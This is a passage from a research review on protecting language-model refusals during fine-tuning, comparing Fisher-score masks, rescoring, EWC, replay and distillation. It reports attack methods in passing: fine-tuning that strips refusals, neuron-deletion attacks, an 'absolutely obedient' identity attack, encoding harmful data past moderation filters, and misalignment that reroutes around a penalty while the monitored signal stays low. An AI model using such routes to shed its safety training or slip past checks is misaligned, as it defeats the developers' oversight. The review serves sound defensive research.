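For the first, they computed gradients on 100 safe replies from BeaverTails, a public collection of safe and unsafe answers. For each weight matrix, they used a random projection to compress each gradient to 4,096 numbers, then built a Fisher matrix from the results. A few directions dominated in every layer, partly because of the method. If each reply supplies one gradient, the matrix can have at most 100 directions with any sensitivity, out of 4,096.

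For the second, they defined an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, where Δ is the compressed change in the weights after fine-tuning and F is the Fisher matrix from before fine-tuning. This score is twice the quadratic estimate of the damage. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets, and had Gemini-2.5-Flash rate the harmfulness of replies to 520 AdvBench requests from 1 to 5.

When all the weights were trained, the overlap score mostly separated the dangerous datasets from the benign ones. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, training on 100 mathematics problems raised harmfulness from 1.11 to 1.38, while training on 100 examples of risky financial advice, which had a much higher overlap score, raised it to 3.82. The exception was a set of 100 ordinary-looking instructions that earlier researchers had picked because they were effective at damaging refusals. It raised harmfulness to 3.70,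 but its overlap score was not clearly higher than those of the benign datasets.

With LoRA there was no such clear relationship, although the harm varied even more. The same financial advice raised Llama-3.2-3B's harmfulness to 4.71, while the mathematics problems left it at 1.10. Springer and colleagues suggest either that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weights, which would make the starting Fisher matrix a poor guide, or that curvature matters more under LoRA. They tested neither explanation. The result matters in practice because many developers use LoRA.

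None of this tests the central claim. A high overlap at the end of training could come from curvature or equally from a gradient that pointed towards the sensitive directions from the first step. Separating the two would require measuring γ, which Springer and colleagues say still takes too much computation for models of this size. They also took no measurements during training and did not try a mask or projection.

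### How the types of unit change

Li and Kim measured staleness more directly. They sorted the units of Llama-2-7B-chat into their four types, fine-tuned the model on Dolly, a dataset of ordinary instructions and answers, then sorted the units again. The table shows each type's share of all units in the model.

| Type before training | Share before | Kept its type | Became complex | Became utility-critical |
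|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-critical | 1.30% | 0.44% | 0.85% | 0.00% |
| Utility-critical | 13.27% | 12.14% | 1.12% | (same type) |
| Complex | 70.57% | 69.19% | (same type) | 1.32% |
| Redundant | 14.86% | 7.38% | 7.44% | 0.05% |

Only about a third of the safety-critical units kept their type during fine-tuning. Li and Kim conclude that fine-tuning repurposes units that served safety for the new task. They write that many safety-critical and complex units became utility-critical, but their figures give little support for this. Almost none of the safety-critical units and at most 2% of the complex ones became utility-critical. The safety-critical units that changed became complex, so they may still contribute to safety.

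The attention heads are a small exception. None of the safety-critical heads kept its type, and about a quarter became utility-critical. But the percentages correspond to only 4 safety-critical heads out of the model's 1,024, so that quarter is probably a single head.

Freezing too many units mainly wastes capacity for learning, so it matters more whether units outside the mask became important. After training, safety-critical units made up 0.45% of the model, and nearly all of them had been safety-critical before. A mask that froze the original group would therefore have covered almost all of the later one. Because the group shrank, the number of units in both groups divided by the number in either is only about 0.34.

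The redundant units pose the greater risk. Half of them became complex, and a mask aimed at safety would have left them unfrozen. Li and Kim think these units mainly came to support the new task, which seems plausible because the training data were ordinary instructions. But their classification as complex doesn't confirm this, because the complex group is a catch-all.

The types are also a coarse measure. A unit near a cut-off can change type after a small change in either score, and a safety-critical unit becomes complex if its utility score rises while its safety score stays the same. It would be useful to compare these results with a training run that leaves refusals intact. If as many units change type in that run, the changes do little to explain why refusals weaken. Li and Kim also report that freezing reduced both the safety damage in their tests and the conversion of safety units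 into utility units, but they give no figures for the conversion.

### Misalignment that returns through other features

*BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of rerouting. It studies emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on narrow data. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers to unrelated test prompts from 0% to 40%.

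Ustaomeroglu and Qu's method protects internal features instead of weights. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate small network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a very large list. They applied it to layer 20 of the model's 32 layers and looked for features that cause the bad behaviour. They kept a feature only if strengthening its misaligned direction made the original model misbehave and weakening it made the misaligned model behave better, which left 20 features.

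Training included a penalty whenever one of these features moved further in the misaligned direction than it did in a frozen copy of the original model. After one pass through the data, a penalty strength of 1,000 cut misalignment from 40% to 21%. A strength of 100,000 cut it to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were incoherent.

The protection wore off with longer training. With the penalty strength set to 3,000, the model was misaligned on about 32% of test prompts after two passes through the data. The penalty's value stayed close to zero throughout, so the 20 features had not returned. The model had learned to produce the behaviour in another way that still satisfied the constraint.

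Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested three explanations, which may overlap:

- **The features changed their meaning.** This would be a form of staleness. The autoencoder could still reconstruct the hidden states accurately after long training, which counts against the idea, but only weakly, because good reconstruction overall does not show that each feature still does the same job.
- **Later layers worked around the constraint.** The penalty acts on layer 20, so layers 21 to 32 could learn to misbehave on their own. Misalignment still returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze all of those layers, so this route is at least not necessary.
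- **Other features in layer 20 took over.** For each word the misaligned model generated, they replaced its hidden state at layer 20 with the original model's. Misalignment fell to 0%, and the answers stayed coherent. The signal for misbehaviour was therefore already present at layer 20, outside the 20 blocked features.

They then repeated the search for features on the model whose misalignment had returned. The best 20 features they found had an average steering score of 14%, compared with 24% for the original set. A steering score adds how much misalignment a feature can cause in the original model to how much it can remove from the misaligned one, so it cannot show whether the new features already had these effects at the start or gained them during training. The original selection was too narrow if they had them at the start, and became out of date if they gained them later.

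Penalising a larger set of features, including newly found ones, kept misalignment consistently lower during long training. But this set had 100 features, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu found elsewhere that larger sets generally suppress misalignment better, wherever the features come from. A fair test of rescoring would compare this set with 100 features chosen only from the first search.

The experiment is also an extreme test of a safeguard. The new data taught the model to give bad advice, so the gradient kept pushing towards something close to the behaviour that the penalty was meant to prevent. Harmless data would create much less pressure to get around the penalty. Still, the result shows that behaviour can change even when the constraint holds. A developer who checked only that the frozen weights had not changed, or that the penalty was low, would have missed the return of misalignment.

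### Searching again for safety neurons during training

*NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) repeats the scoring during training. The method is meant to spread refusal over so many neurons that an attacker who obtains the finished model could not remove it by deleting a few.

Every 200 steps, the training program fits a linear classifier in each layer to separate harmful from harmless requests, using 750 of each. It treats the 5% of neurons with the largest weights for "harmful" as the current safety neurons. It then sets them to zero in an extra run of the model and trains the model to refuse anyway. The remaining neurons have to take over producing refusals, and the next search finds some of them, which the program then sets to zero as well. The program also trains the model to refuse with all its neurons working, and to give similar answers whether or not the safety neurons are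 set to zero.

Gao and colleagues tested whether repeating the search helps by replacing it with a one-off search from SafeNeuron, an earlier defence. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to classify film reviews and then attacked it by deleting safety neurons. The attack success rate was 4% with the repeated search and 29% with the one-off search.

Gao and colleagues interpret this as evidence that a single estimate becomes outdated during training. They may be right, but the one-off version also used a different method to choose neurons, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of method. A cleaner test would run the same classifiers only once, at the start.

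They came closer to that when they varied the interval between searches. Shorter intervals took more computing time, and the defence stayed robust over a wide range of intervals. This suggests that very frequent updates are unnecessary, but it does not show how much of the gap between 4% and 29% comes from timing.

A list of safety neurons probably goes out of date faster under NeuronGuard than in ordinary fine-tuning, because NeuronGuard deliberately moves refusal from one group of neurons to another. A mask is meant to keep refusal where it is, so its scores may last longer. Refusal that survives the deletion attack also may not survive further training, and vice versa.

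### Running averages and scores from the path

The cheapest way to keep scores current is a running average. At each update, the program computes squared gradients on a small batch and blends them into the old scores:

Fᵢ ← (1 − α)Fᵢ + α × (new squared gradient)

With α = 0.1, the starting scores keep 12% of their weight after 20 updates. With a larger α, the scores follow the model more closely but are noisier, because each new batch counts for more.

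*Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) uses such an average in a continual-learning method for image classifiers. The average runs over the task the network is currently learning, so the Fisher scores for that task are ready when it ends. It does not measure how the importance of parameters for earlier tasks has changed since those tasks ended. Refusal scores will stay current while a model trains on mathematics only if the batches used for the average contain refusals.

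Riemannian Walk adds a score taken from the path of training to these Fisher scores, and uses the sum in place of Fᵢ in a penalty like EWC's. Like Synaptic Intelligence, it computes the path score from how much each parameter's movement contributed to the fall in loss. It divides this contribution by ½FᵢΔθᵢ², which is roughly how much the movement changed the model's output probabilities, instead of by the squared distance travelled. A parameter that lowers the loss by 0.02 while moving 0.1 with a Fisher score of 1 gets a path score of 0.02/0.005, or 4.

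A path score can detect importance that Fisher information measured at the end of training misses. In the θ₁ + θ₂² example, if the old training had moved θ₂ from 1 to nearly 0, its Fisher score would be almost zero by the end, but its path score would not, because that move lowered the loss. A penalty based on the path score would then discourage moving θ₂ back up.

However, the path score covers regions that the old training passed through, and new training may go somewhere else. Like Synaptic Intelligence, it also needs a record of the original training. A company without one could start a new record during its own fine-tuning by multiplying each parameter's update by the gradient of the loss on reference refusals and adding up the results. The totals would show which parameters had done the most harm so far, but only after the harm had begun, and the company would have to compute the gradient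 on refusals at every step.

### Periodic rescoring and what it costs

The most direct remedy is to recompute the scores on the reference data periodically and build a new mask each time. If a developer trains with 16 examples per step and rescores on 500 reference examples every 200 steps, this adds 500 gradients to every 3,200, or about 16% more computation. Rescoring every 50 steps adds about 63%. Fisher scores would require even more computation.

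Rescoring also changes which parameters are frozen. Unfreezing a parameter because its score has dropped gives up protection that may still be useful, but if the program never unfreezes anything, the frozen share keeps growing. A mask that starts with 10% of the parameters and adds another 2% at each of ten rescorings ends up freezing 30%. The program must also clear the optimiser's momentum for newly frozen weights.

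Projection can benefit more from rescoring than masking can. In the θ₁ + θ₂² example, a projection that recomputes the sensitive direction at every small step would lower θ₁ as θ₂ rises, which keeps the output close to 0. Training on the new task could then move θ₂ to 1 with almost no harm to the old task. A mask that swaps its one frozen parameter when the ranking changes would stop θ₂ at 0.5, by which point the old loss would have reached 0.031. However, in a model with billions of parameters, computing directions is much harder than computing one score per parameter.

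Rescoring does not solve rerouting, because even constant rescoring would come too late in the product example. Protecting the existing behaviour in that case requires freezing more parameters or penalising changes to low-scoring parameters as well. Either option restricts the new learning more.

### Rescoring a model that is already damaged

Rescoring can also preserve damage, because a score measures how much a parameter supports the model's behaviour at the time of scoring. If training has already weakened refusals, the new scores can lead to freezing the parameters that support the weakened behaviour.

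The exact Fisher information is especially vulnerable because it weights possible answers by the model's own probabilities. In the earlier example with two answers, the score on the logit is about 0.001 whether the model refuses with probability 0.999 or 0.001, so the score can't be used to distinguish a model that reliably refuses from one that reliably complies. A developer who collects fresh reference answers from the damaged model makes the same mistake more directly, because some of those answers will no longer be refusals.

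Keeping the original refusals as reference data avoids this problem but creates another. The empirical score rises from 0.000001 to 0.998 as the probability of refusing falls from 0.999 to 0.001. The highest scores then go to the parameters that could most easily restore the refusals, so freezing them would make recovery harder. Guo and colleagues restored broken refusals with only ten safety examples, and a mask applied after the damage might have prevented that repair.

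EWC, whose penalty pulls parameters towards stored values, can have a similar problem. If the program replaces those values with the current ones whenever it rescores, the penalty starts to pull the model towards its damaged state. The program can avoid this by keeping the original values. With a mask, it can reset a newly important parameter to its original value before freezing it, although this may disrupt other parameters that have since adapted to the changed value.

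A safer routine is to test refusals before every rescoring, on requests not used for scoring or the final evaluation. If the attack success rate has risen, the program should return to the last checkpoint that passed and rescore there. The test detects both rerouting and stale scores because it measures refusals directly, at least for the kinds of request it includes.

One advantage of the safeguard is that it needs the reference data only once, and rescoring loses that advantage. A developer who has refusals available throughout training could use the same computation for replay, which trains on them directly. Any study of periodic rescoring should therefore compare it with replay under an equal computing budget. NeuronGuard's results do not show which works better, because its training includes refusal examples alongside the repeated search.

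## Results when the new training data are harmless

Harmless data should be the easiest case for the safeguard, because nothing in them rewards the model for answering harmful requests, but the two most direct tests of freezing safety parameters disagree. Wei and colleagues (2024) found that freezing resisted only minor changes to the model, while Li and Kim (2026) reported that it preserves refusals well. Part of the disagreement comes from the very different ways they trained their models. Neither experiment shows whether it matters which parameters stay frozen, or only how many.

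### The two freezing experiments

Wei and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat on 10, 50 or 100 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. In each run they froze the weights that scored highest on refusals and trained the rest. They tested the model on the 100 AdvBench requests they had not used to score the weights. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of responses with no refusal phrase.

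| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 10% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 29% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing two-thirds of the weights cut the attack success rate by more than half when the model was fine-tuned on 10 examples, but made little difference with 100. Inaccurate importance scores probably don't fully explain the weak effect at 100 examples, because freezing that many weights would cover most of the roughly 3% that matter only to refusals even if the scores ranked weights poorly. Wei and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning creates alternative pathways through the unfrozen weights.

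Li and Kim built their masks from the four types of unit they had identified. The smaller mask froze the safety-critical units and the top-ranked complex ones, about 7% of all units in Llama-2-7B-chat. The larger mask froze every safety-critical and complex unit, about 72% of the units in Llama-2 and 87% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained on all 52,000 Alpaca examples, and on Dolly and GSM8K. The table shows the ASR on AdvBench, again measured by checking for refusal phrases. The last column shows the share of the increase in ASR that the larger mask prevented.

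| Model and new data | Before | No mask | Smaller mask | Larger mask | Increase prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, Alpaca | 0.2% | 5.3% | 3.0% | 2.1% | 63% |
| Llama-2, Dolly | 0.2% | 11.9% | 3.7% | 2.9% | 77% |
| Llama-2, GSM8K | 0.2% | 5.4% | 1.9% | 1.7% | 70% |
| Llama-3, Alpaca | 1.5% | 14.2% | 11.2% | 11.0% | 26% |
| Llama-3, Dolly | 1.5% | 61.2% | 51.4% | 40.6% | 35% |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca | 15.2% | 89.6% | 74.0% | 72.2% | 23% |
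| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 15.2% | 97.3% | 72.3% | 66.3% | 38% |

In Llama-2, the smaller mask provided most of the benefit. The other two models gained much less. Li and Kim argue that a weakly aligned model can't be expected to stay safe during training. This explanation fits Mistral, which answered 15% of the requests before any training, but not Llama-3, which answered only 1.5%.

To save computation, Li and Kim also froze the first 12 of Llama-3's 32 layers, apparently in every run with that model, including the one without a mask. If the trainable units are spread evenly over the layers, the larger mask and the frozen layers together left only about 8% of the model's units free to change. The ASR after Dolly training still reached 40.6%.

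### Why the two experiments disagree

The results differ even when no parameters are frozen. Training on 100 Alpaca examples raised the ASR to 94% in Wei and colleagues' experiment, while training on all 52,000 raised it to only 5.3% in Li and Kim's, which used the same model and a similar test. There must have been an important difference in how the two teams trained or tested the model, perhaps in the learning rate, the number of passes through the data or the format of the prompts. Li and Kim's comparison with the earlier mask doesn't show that theirs is better. They call their method far more robust because it withstood the whole dataset, whereas the earlier mask failed after 50 examples, but their unprotected model also kept most of its refusals after training on the whole dataset.

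The ASR scale exaggerates the difference in how well a mask works against mild and severe damage. Suppose the probability of refusal is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and z is 5 before training. Lowering z by 3 raises the ASR to 12%, and lowering it by 8 raises the ASR to 95%. A mask that prevents a quarter of the fall in z cuts the ASR from 12% to 6% in the mild case, but only from 95% to 73% in the severe one.

The severity of the damage can't fully explain how well freezing works. Alpaca damaged Llama-3 about as much as Dolly damaged Llama-2, yet the larger mask prevented 26% of the increase in Llama-3 and 77% in Llama-2. Its effectiveness also seems to depend on the model.

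Freezing whole neurons rather than individual weights may also make a difference. Wei and colleagues ranked weights within each row, so even their largest mask probably left about a third of each neuron's input weights free to change. Li and Kim froze whole neurons and channels. A frozen neuron gives the same output as before whenever its inputs are the same, which is a stronger guarantee than freezing only some of its weights provides.

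The studies also differ in how they used scores: Wei and colleagues froze the weights with the highest scores on refusals, whereas Li and Kim ranked units by how much higher they scored on refusals than on ordinary instructions. This difference should matter most for small masks, since the larger ones cover most of the model under either ranking. Testing both scores and both kinds of unit with one training recipe would show how much each contributes.

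Li and Kim's AdvBench results probably overstate the mask's benefit somewhat. Their starting ASR of 0.19% corresponds to one request in 520, which suggests that they tested on the full AdvBench set, and 420 of those requests had supplied the reference data for scoring. They also tested the models on HEx-PHI, a separate collection of harmful requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. After Dolly training, the share of Llama-2's responses with the worst harm rating rose from 0.3% to 18.8% without the mask and to 9.0% with the larger mask. The mask therefore prevented about half of the increase, compared with 77% on AdvBench.

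Masking also gave some protection against disguised requests. These were 120 requests with adversarial suffixes, which are strings of text that an automated search selects to break refusals. Llama-2's ASR on them was 33% before training, 63% after Dolly training without a mask, and 41% after Dolly training with the larger mask.

### The random-mask control

A mask can protect refusals by freezing the parameters they depend on, or simply by reducing how much the model changes. To tell these apart, a researcher can compare the mask with random masks that freeze the same kind of unit and the same share of each matrix. The researcher should try several random masks, since any one of them may happen to freeze important parameters.

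A fair comparison also requires equal performance on the new task, because a model that has learned less will usually have forgotten less. Suppose a run with a scored mask ends with an ASR of 4% and 30% accuracy on the new task, and a run with a random mask ends with an ASR of 6% and 33% accuracy. If the random-mask run also had an ASR of 4% when its accuracy passed 30%, the scores gave no additional protection.

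Earlier tests on other abilities suggest that both effects are real. When Yamaguchi and colleagues adapted chat models to new languages, freezing random columns prevented a little over half as much of the loss in chat and instruction-following as freezing columns chosen by score.

For refusals, Li and Kim compared their mask with two other deliberate choices of parameters to freeze. One was an earlier method that freezes the neurons whose removal most changes a layer's output on harmful requests, except those that also matter for Wikipedia text. Li and Kim enlarged this mask to 6.3% of the model, close to the size of their own smaller mask. After Alpaca training, the ASR on AdvBench was 4.4% with the earlier method and 3.0% with theirs. On HEx-PHI, judged by the safety classifier Llama Guard, the ASR was 12.4% with the earlier method, 12.1% with theirs and 18.4% with no mask.

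The other comparison was with SPPFT, which freezes a band of neighbouring layers. Both methods froze 28% of the parameters. After Alpaca training, the ASR on HEx-PHI was 12.1% with SPPFT and 8.2% with Li and Kim's choice of parameters. The gap was smaller after GSM8K training, 11.8% against 10.3%. The choice of parameters therefore seems to make some difference, but we can't tell from these comparisons how much of the protection a random mask would have given.

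Li and Kim also argue that it matters which parameters are frozen, because LoRA and two other methods that train few parameters did more damage than training the whole model. After Alpaca training, the share of responses with the worst harm rating was 25% with LoRA, 16% with full training and 4.5% with the larger mask. Training few parameters therefore doesn't guarantee safety. However, this comparison can't replace one with a random mask, because LoRA can change every entry of the matrices it adapts.

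The runs went some way towards equalising performance on the new task, since extra passes through the data brought the masked models' training loss at least as low as that of the unmasked models. Masked and unmasked models also scored similarly on ten general tests, but those tests are a weak measure of new learning because fine-tuning changed most of the scores by only a few points. Accuracy on held-out examples of the new task would be a better measure.

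### Half Fine-Tuning

Hui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HFT*, tested a mask that uses no importance scores. Their method, Half Fine-Tuning, randomly freezes half of the weight matrices in a model's layers and trains the others. It typically freezes two of the four attention matrices in each layer and one or two of the three feed-forward matrices. When training has several stages, it chooses a new half to freeze at each one.

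Fine-tuning Llama-2 models on a large collection of instructions lowered their accuracy on three sets of quiz questions about world knowledge. The 7B model's average accuracy fell from 22.9% to 14.7% with full training and to 18.1% with Half Fine-Tuning. The 13B model's fell from 15.7% to 4.9% with full training and to 7.8% with Half Fine-Tuning. The random mask used in Half Fine-Tuning thus prevented 41% of the loss in the smaller model and 27% in the larger one. The average score on six tests of general ability was also 2 to 3 points higher than with full training, so the mask did not weaken the new skills.

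The structure of a random mask also matters. Hui and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat on eight tasks in turn and measured the average change in performance on earlier tasks. The change was −10.2% with full training, −9.2% when they froze half the matrices, drawn from anywhere in the model, −8.3% when they froze every other layer, and −5.6% when they froze half the matrices within each layer. A scored mask that spreads its frozen weights evenly across matrices could therefore beat a badly structured random mask even if its scores were useless.

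Comparisons of forgetting need to include performance on the new task. When Hui and colleagues also froze the layers that convert words into numbers and back, forgetting shrank further, to −2.2%. But the overall score across the eight tasks fell from 51.3 to 46.1, so the model forgot less partly because it had learned less.

These tests measure knowledge and skills. A random mask might protect refusals less well if refusals depend on a small share of the weights, since it would leave about half of those weights free to change.

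### Learning less as an explanation

The clearest evidence that freezing works by limiting learning comes from *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 factual questions it could already answer and 8,000 it could not. They then tested it on other questions it had answered reliably before training, and counted each newly wrong answer as a hallucination. They repeated the experiment with parts of the model frozen.

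| Part trained | New facts learned | Old facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward parts | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| First two feed-forward matrices | 24.2% | 88.3% |
| Last feed-forward matrix | 8.6% | 91.8% |
| Attention parts | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| One attention matrix (the query matrix) | 0.6% | 90.1% |

When Kaplan and colleagues trained the whole model on only the questions it could already answer, it kept 95.8% of the old facts. They conclude that forgetting depends on how many new facts the model learns, whichever parameters are frozen. Their results broadly support this, though the pattern is less regular than they say. Training the query matrix taught the model fewer new facts than training the last feed-forward matrix, but the model also kept fewer old ones. These masks all cover whole types of matrix, so a scored mask could still preserve more than a random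 one at the same level of new learning.

One experiment compared elastic weight consolidation (EWC), using Fisher scores computed from known facts, with a penalty that treated all parameters equally. EWC kept 82.6% of the old facts and the equal penalty kept 80.9%, while both models learned about 95% of the new facts. Ordinary training kept 78.0%, so the equal penalty was a weak safeguard, and the Fisher scores improved it by less than 2 points. A much stronger EWC penalty kept 86.9%, but the model then learned only 44% of the new facts.

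Limiting changes in the model's outputs worked far better. In self-distillation, a frozen copy of the model processes the same training examples, and a penalty keeps the trained model's output probabilities close to the copy's. The model retained 90.8% of the old facts and learned 93.4% of the new ones. Every parameter can still change, so the method needs no importance scores.

The same trade-off appeared with ordinary instructions. After training on 15,000 Alpaca examples, the fully trained model scored 79.5% on a set of known facts, while the model with only attention trainable scored 86.0%. A judge model preferred the fully trained model's answers to reference answers 50.5% of the time, compared with 47.2% for the attention-only model. This 3.3-point gap is only slightly larger than the variation between repeated tests.

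It is unclear whether this explanation applies to refusals. Arithmetic problems contain few new facts, yet training on them weakens refusals. Li and Kim's mask also protected refusals even though the masked models reached as low a training loss as the unmasked ones, which is hard to explain if the mask worked only by slowing learning.

### Freezing the bottom layers

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, found an effective mask that depends only on a parameter's position in the network. They trained a small language model on invented biographies of 100,000 people, then on answering questions about those people, and finally on questions about 20,000 new people.

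Accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps of the final stage. To check whether the knowledge was gone, Zheng and colleagues briefly retrained the model on questions about half of the first group and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100%, and it still reached 96% when they retrained the model at the end of the final stage. They call this drop in accuracy spurious forgetting, because the model still had the knowledge but had stopped using it to answer the questions.

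They analysed the weights and traced the early damage largely to the bottom layers, which are nearest the input. Freezing those layers raised final accuracy on the old task from 11% to 44%, while other methods that used no stored examples reached at most 22%. The position of the frozen weights evidently matters, at least for this kind of forgetting, although the model still lost more than half of its old performance.

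The model lost most of its old performance in the first 150 of 62,500 steps, when scores taken at the start would have had little time to become outdated. The new task's gradient also pointed against the old task from the beginning, whereas in Springer and colleagues' theory the first updates look harmless and the damage builds up later through curvature.

Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat on ten examples that gave it the identity of an absolutely obedient assistant, and its refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 100% to zero. Training it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals restored the rate to about 99%. They also report that freezing the bottom layers helps preserve safety. But when Li and Kim froze the first 12 layers of Llama-3, it still lost many of its refusals, so freezing these layers doesn't work reliably for every model and dataset.

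### EWC compared with replay and distillation

Alssum and colleagues compared EWC with methods that don't rely on importance scores. They started from the base version of Llama-2-7B, which has no safety training, and aligned it on 10,000 examples. Half were harmful requests with refusals, and half were harmless requests that looked harmful, included so that the model would not learn to refuse too often. They then used LoRA to train separate copies on mathematics (GSM8K), judging whether film reviews were positive, and writing Python code.

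Three of the other methods illustrate the main alternatives:

- **Dark Experience Replay (DER)** stores safety examples together with the aligned model's raw outputs on them, and trains the model to keep reproducing those outputs. It stored 250 examples for mathematics and film reviews and 500 for code.
- **A-GEM** computes the gradient on stored safety examples at every step. If the new task's update would raise the loss on them, it removes the conflicting part.
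- **Learning without Forgetting (LwF)** stores no safety examples. It penalises changes in the model's final hidden states on the new task's own data.

Each cell in the table gives the average ASR on three sets of harmful requests, followed by performance on the new task.

| Method | Mathematics | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 66.0% / 24.8% | 6.2% / 95.4% | 46.4% / 20.7% |
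| EWC | 44.8% / 23.8% | 1.6% / 92.2% | 8.7% / 8.5% |
| LwF | 2.7% / 20.4% | 2.1% / 94.5% | 4.3% / 18.9% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% / 22.6% | 1.6% / 95.4% | 0.4% / 20.7% |
| DER | 0.5% / 22.0% | 0.7% / 94.4% | 0.5% / 18.9% |

EWC did well only on film reviews, where plain training had done little damage. On mathematics it left the ASR at 44.8% and barely reduced learning of the new task, which suggests the penalty was too weak. On code the ASR fell to 8.7%, but the share of programming problems the model solved at the first attempt dropped from 20.7% to 8.5%, which suggests the penalty was too strong. A separate λ for each task might have improved both results, but probably not enough to match DER, which kept the ASR at 0.5% on both tasks with a much smaller drop in coding performance.

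On the new tasks, the gap of about 3 points in mathematics between plain training and DER could be chance, because the scores come from only 500 problems. The drop in coding under EWC is clearer, with about 20 fewer problems solved out of 164.

A-GEM is a form of projection that recomputes the protected direction from safety examples at every step, so the direction can't become outdated. It preserved refusals almost as well as DER on harmless data, though not when Alssum and colleagues added harmful examples. EWC, which uses scores from before the new training, did far worse on mathematics. Its scores may have become outdated, but the comparison doesn't establish that as the cause, because A-GEM also has the advantage of seeing safety examples throughout training.

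However, LwF kept the ASR below 5% on all three tasks without safety examples during the new training, so access to them isn't essential. As in Kaplan and colleagues' study of facts, limiting changes in what the model computes protected old behaviour better than limiting changes in its parameters.

Alssum and colleagues did not test a hard mask, so their results don't show how freezing compares with replay on the same model. Their model's alignment may also have been unusually fragile. Mathematics training raised its ASR to 66%. Li and Kim's Llama-2-7B-chat, which had much more extensive safety training from Meta, reached only 18% on HEx-PHI after training on the same kind of problems.

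The evidence on newer and larger models is thin. Both freezing experiments on refusals used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, released in 2023 or 2024. Within that range, freezing prevented a much smaller share of the damage in Llama-3 than in Llama-2. For facts, Kaplan and colleagues repeated their main experiment on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, where self-distillation again prevented about 80% of the forgetting. They also report that training all the attention matrices no longer prevented forgetting, but training only one did. If so, larger models can learn enough through the attention matrices to overwrite old facts, and a mask that works on a small model may need to freeze more of a large one.

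## Results when the new training data are harmful

If the training data pair harmful requests with helpful answers, the model can lower its loss on those examples only by becoming more willing to answer those requests. A safeguard therefore cannot both prevent damage to refusals and let the model learn everything in the data, as it could in principle if the data were harmless.

In the earlier example with two possible answers, when the model refuses with probability 0.999, a training example that rewards complying has a loss of 6.9 and a gradient of 0.999 on the refusal logit, close to the largest possible value. The push against refusals is therefore strongest at the start, whereas in Springer and colleagues' theory the first updates look harmless. A perfect safeguard would have to keep that loss at 6.9. If such examples made up 10% of the data, they would keep the average loss about 0.69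 higher than it could otherwise be, and training would push every unfrozen parameter that could reduce it. Rerouting is thus a more immediate danger than stale scores.

### What the provider controls

Alssum and colleagues study a fine-tuning service in which the provider controls the initial alignment and the fine-tuning, but not the data the customer uploads. That data may contain harmful examples, included accidentally or deliberately. The customer can send requests to the finished model but never receives its weights, so a mask stays in place as long as the provider applies it.

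The provider can filter uploaded data, but Alssum and colleagues cite an attack that encodes harmful data to get past moderation filters. It can also keep safety examples and a copy of the aligned model available during training, or repair the model afterwards. Most of the methods below use at least one of these options.

### Training with 10% harmful examples

Alssum and colleagues repeated their three fine-tuning tasks after replacing 10% of the training examples with harmful questions and answers. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) on three sets of harmful requests.

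| Method | Mathematics | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 76.7% | 78.3% | 86.9% |
| SafeLoRA | 24.4% | 72.4% | 35.5% |
| A-GEM (gradient projection) | 16.6% | 15.0% | 6.8% |
| SafeInstr (refusals mixed into the data) | 5.8% | 6.4% | 7.2% |
| Lisa (alternating safety and task training) | 1.8% | 6.6% | 1.2% |
| LwF (distillation) | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| DER (replay with stored outputs) | 2.3% | 5.9% | 1.7% |

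The effect of the harmful examples is clearest for film reviews, because plain training on harmless reviews had left the ASR at 6.2%. Alssum and colleagues left EWC out of this experiment because they tested only the methods that had balanced safety and learning well on harmless data. EWC's weak results on that data give little reason to expect it to cope with harmful examples.

A-GEM's results suggest that keeping a constraint up to date is not enough. A-GEM recomputes its protected direction at every step, yet its ASR rose from below 2% on harmless data to between 7% and 17% on harmful data. One likely reason is that it protects only the average direction of the safety examples it has just drawn. Suppose that direction is (1, 0), while refusals of another kind of request depend on (0.6, 0.8), and a harmful example pushes the model by (−0.6, −0.8). A-GEM removes the part of the push that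 conflicts with (1, 0). The remainder, (0, −0.8), still does 64% of the original damage to the other refusals.

LwF, which uses distillation, kept the ASR low when 10% of the data were harmful, but not when the share was higher. On mathematics, its ASR was 2.7% with 10% harmful data, 55.6% with 20% and 59.9% with 30%, while DER's was only 4.8% at 30%. LwF's results at 10% need some caution because all three ASRs are identical to those reported for harmless data, which could be a copying error.

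### Staying close to the alignment direction

SafeLoRA and AsFT both start from the difference between the weights of an aligned model and those of its unaligned base version. *Fine-Grained Safety Neurons with Training-Free Continual Projection* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the safety matrix for a layer as VVᵀ divided by the size of V, where V is this difference for that layer. Multiplying an update by this matrix emphasises the directions in which alignment moved the weights most and shrinks the others.

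SafeLoRA applies the matrix after training. In each layer it compares the LoRA update with its projected version, and keeps the projected one if the two differ too much. AsFT (2025) acts during training, penalising updates that move away from the alignment direction. Both methods need only the two sets of weights and no safety examples.

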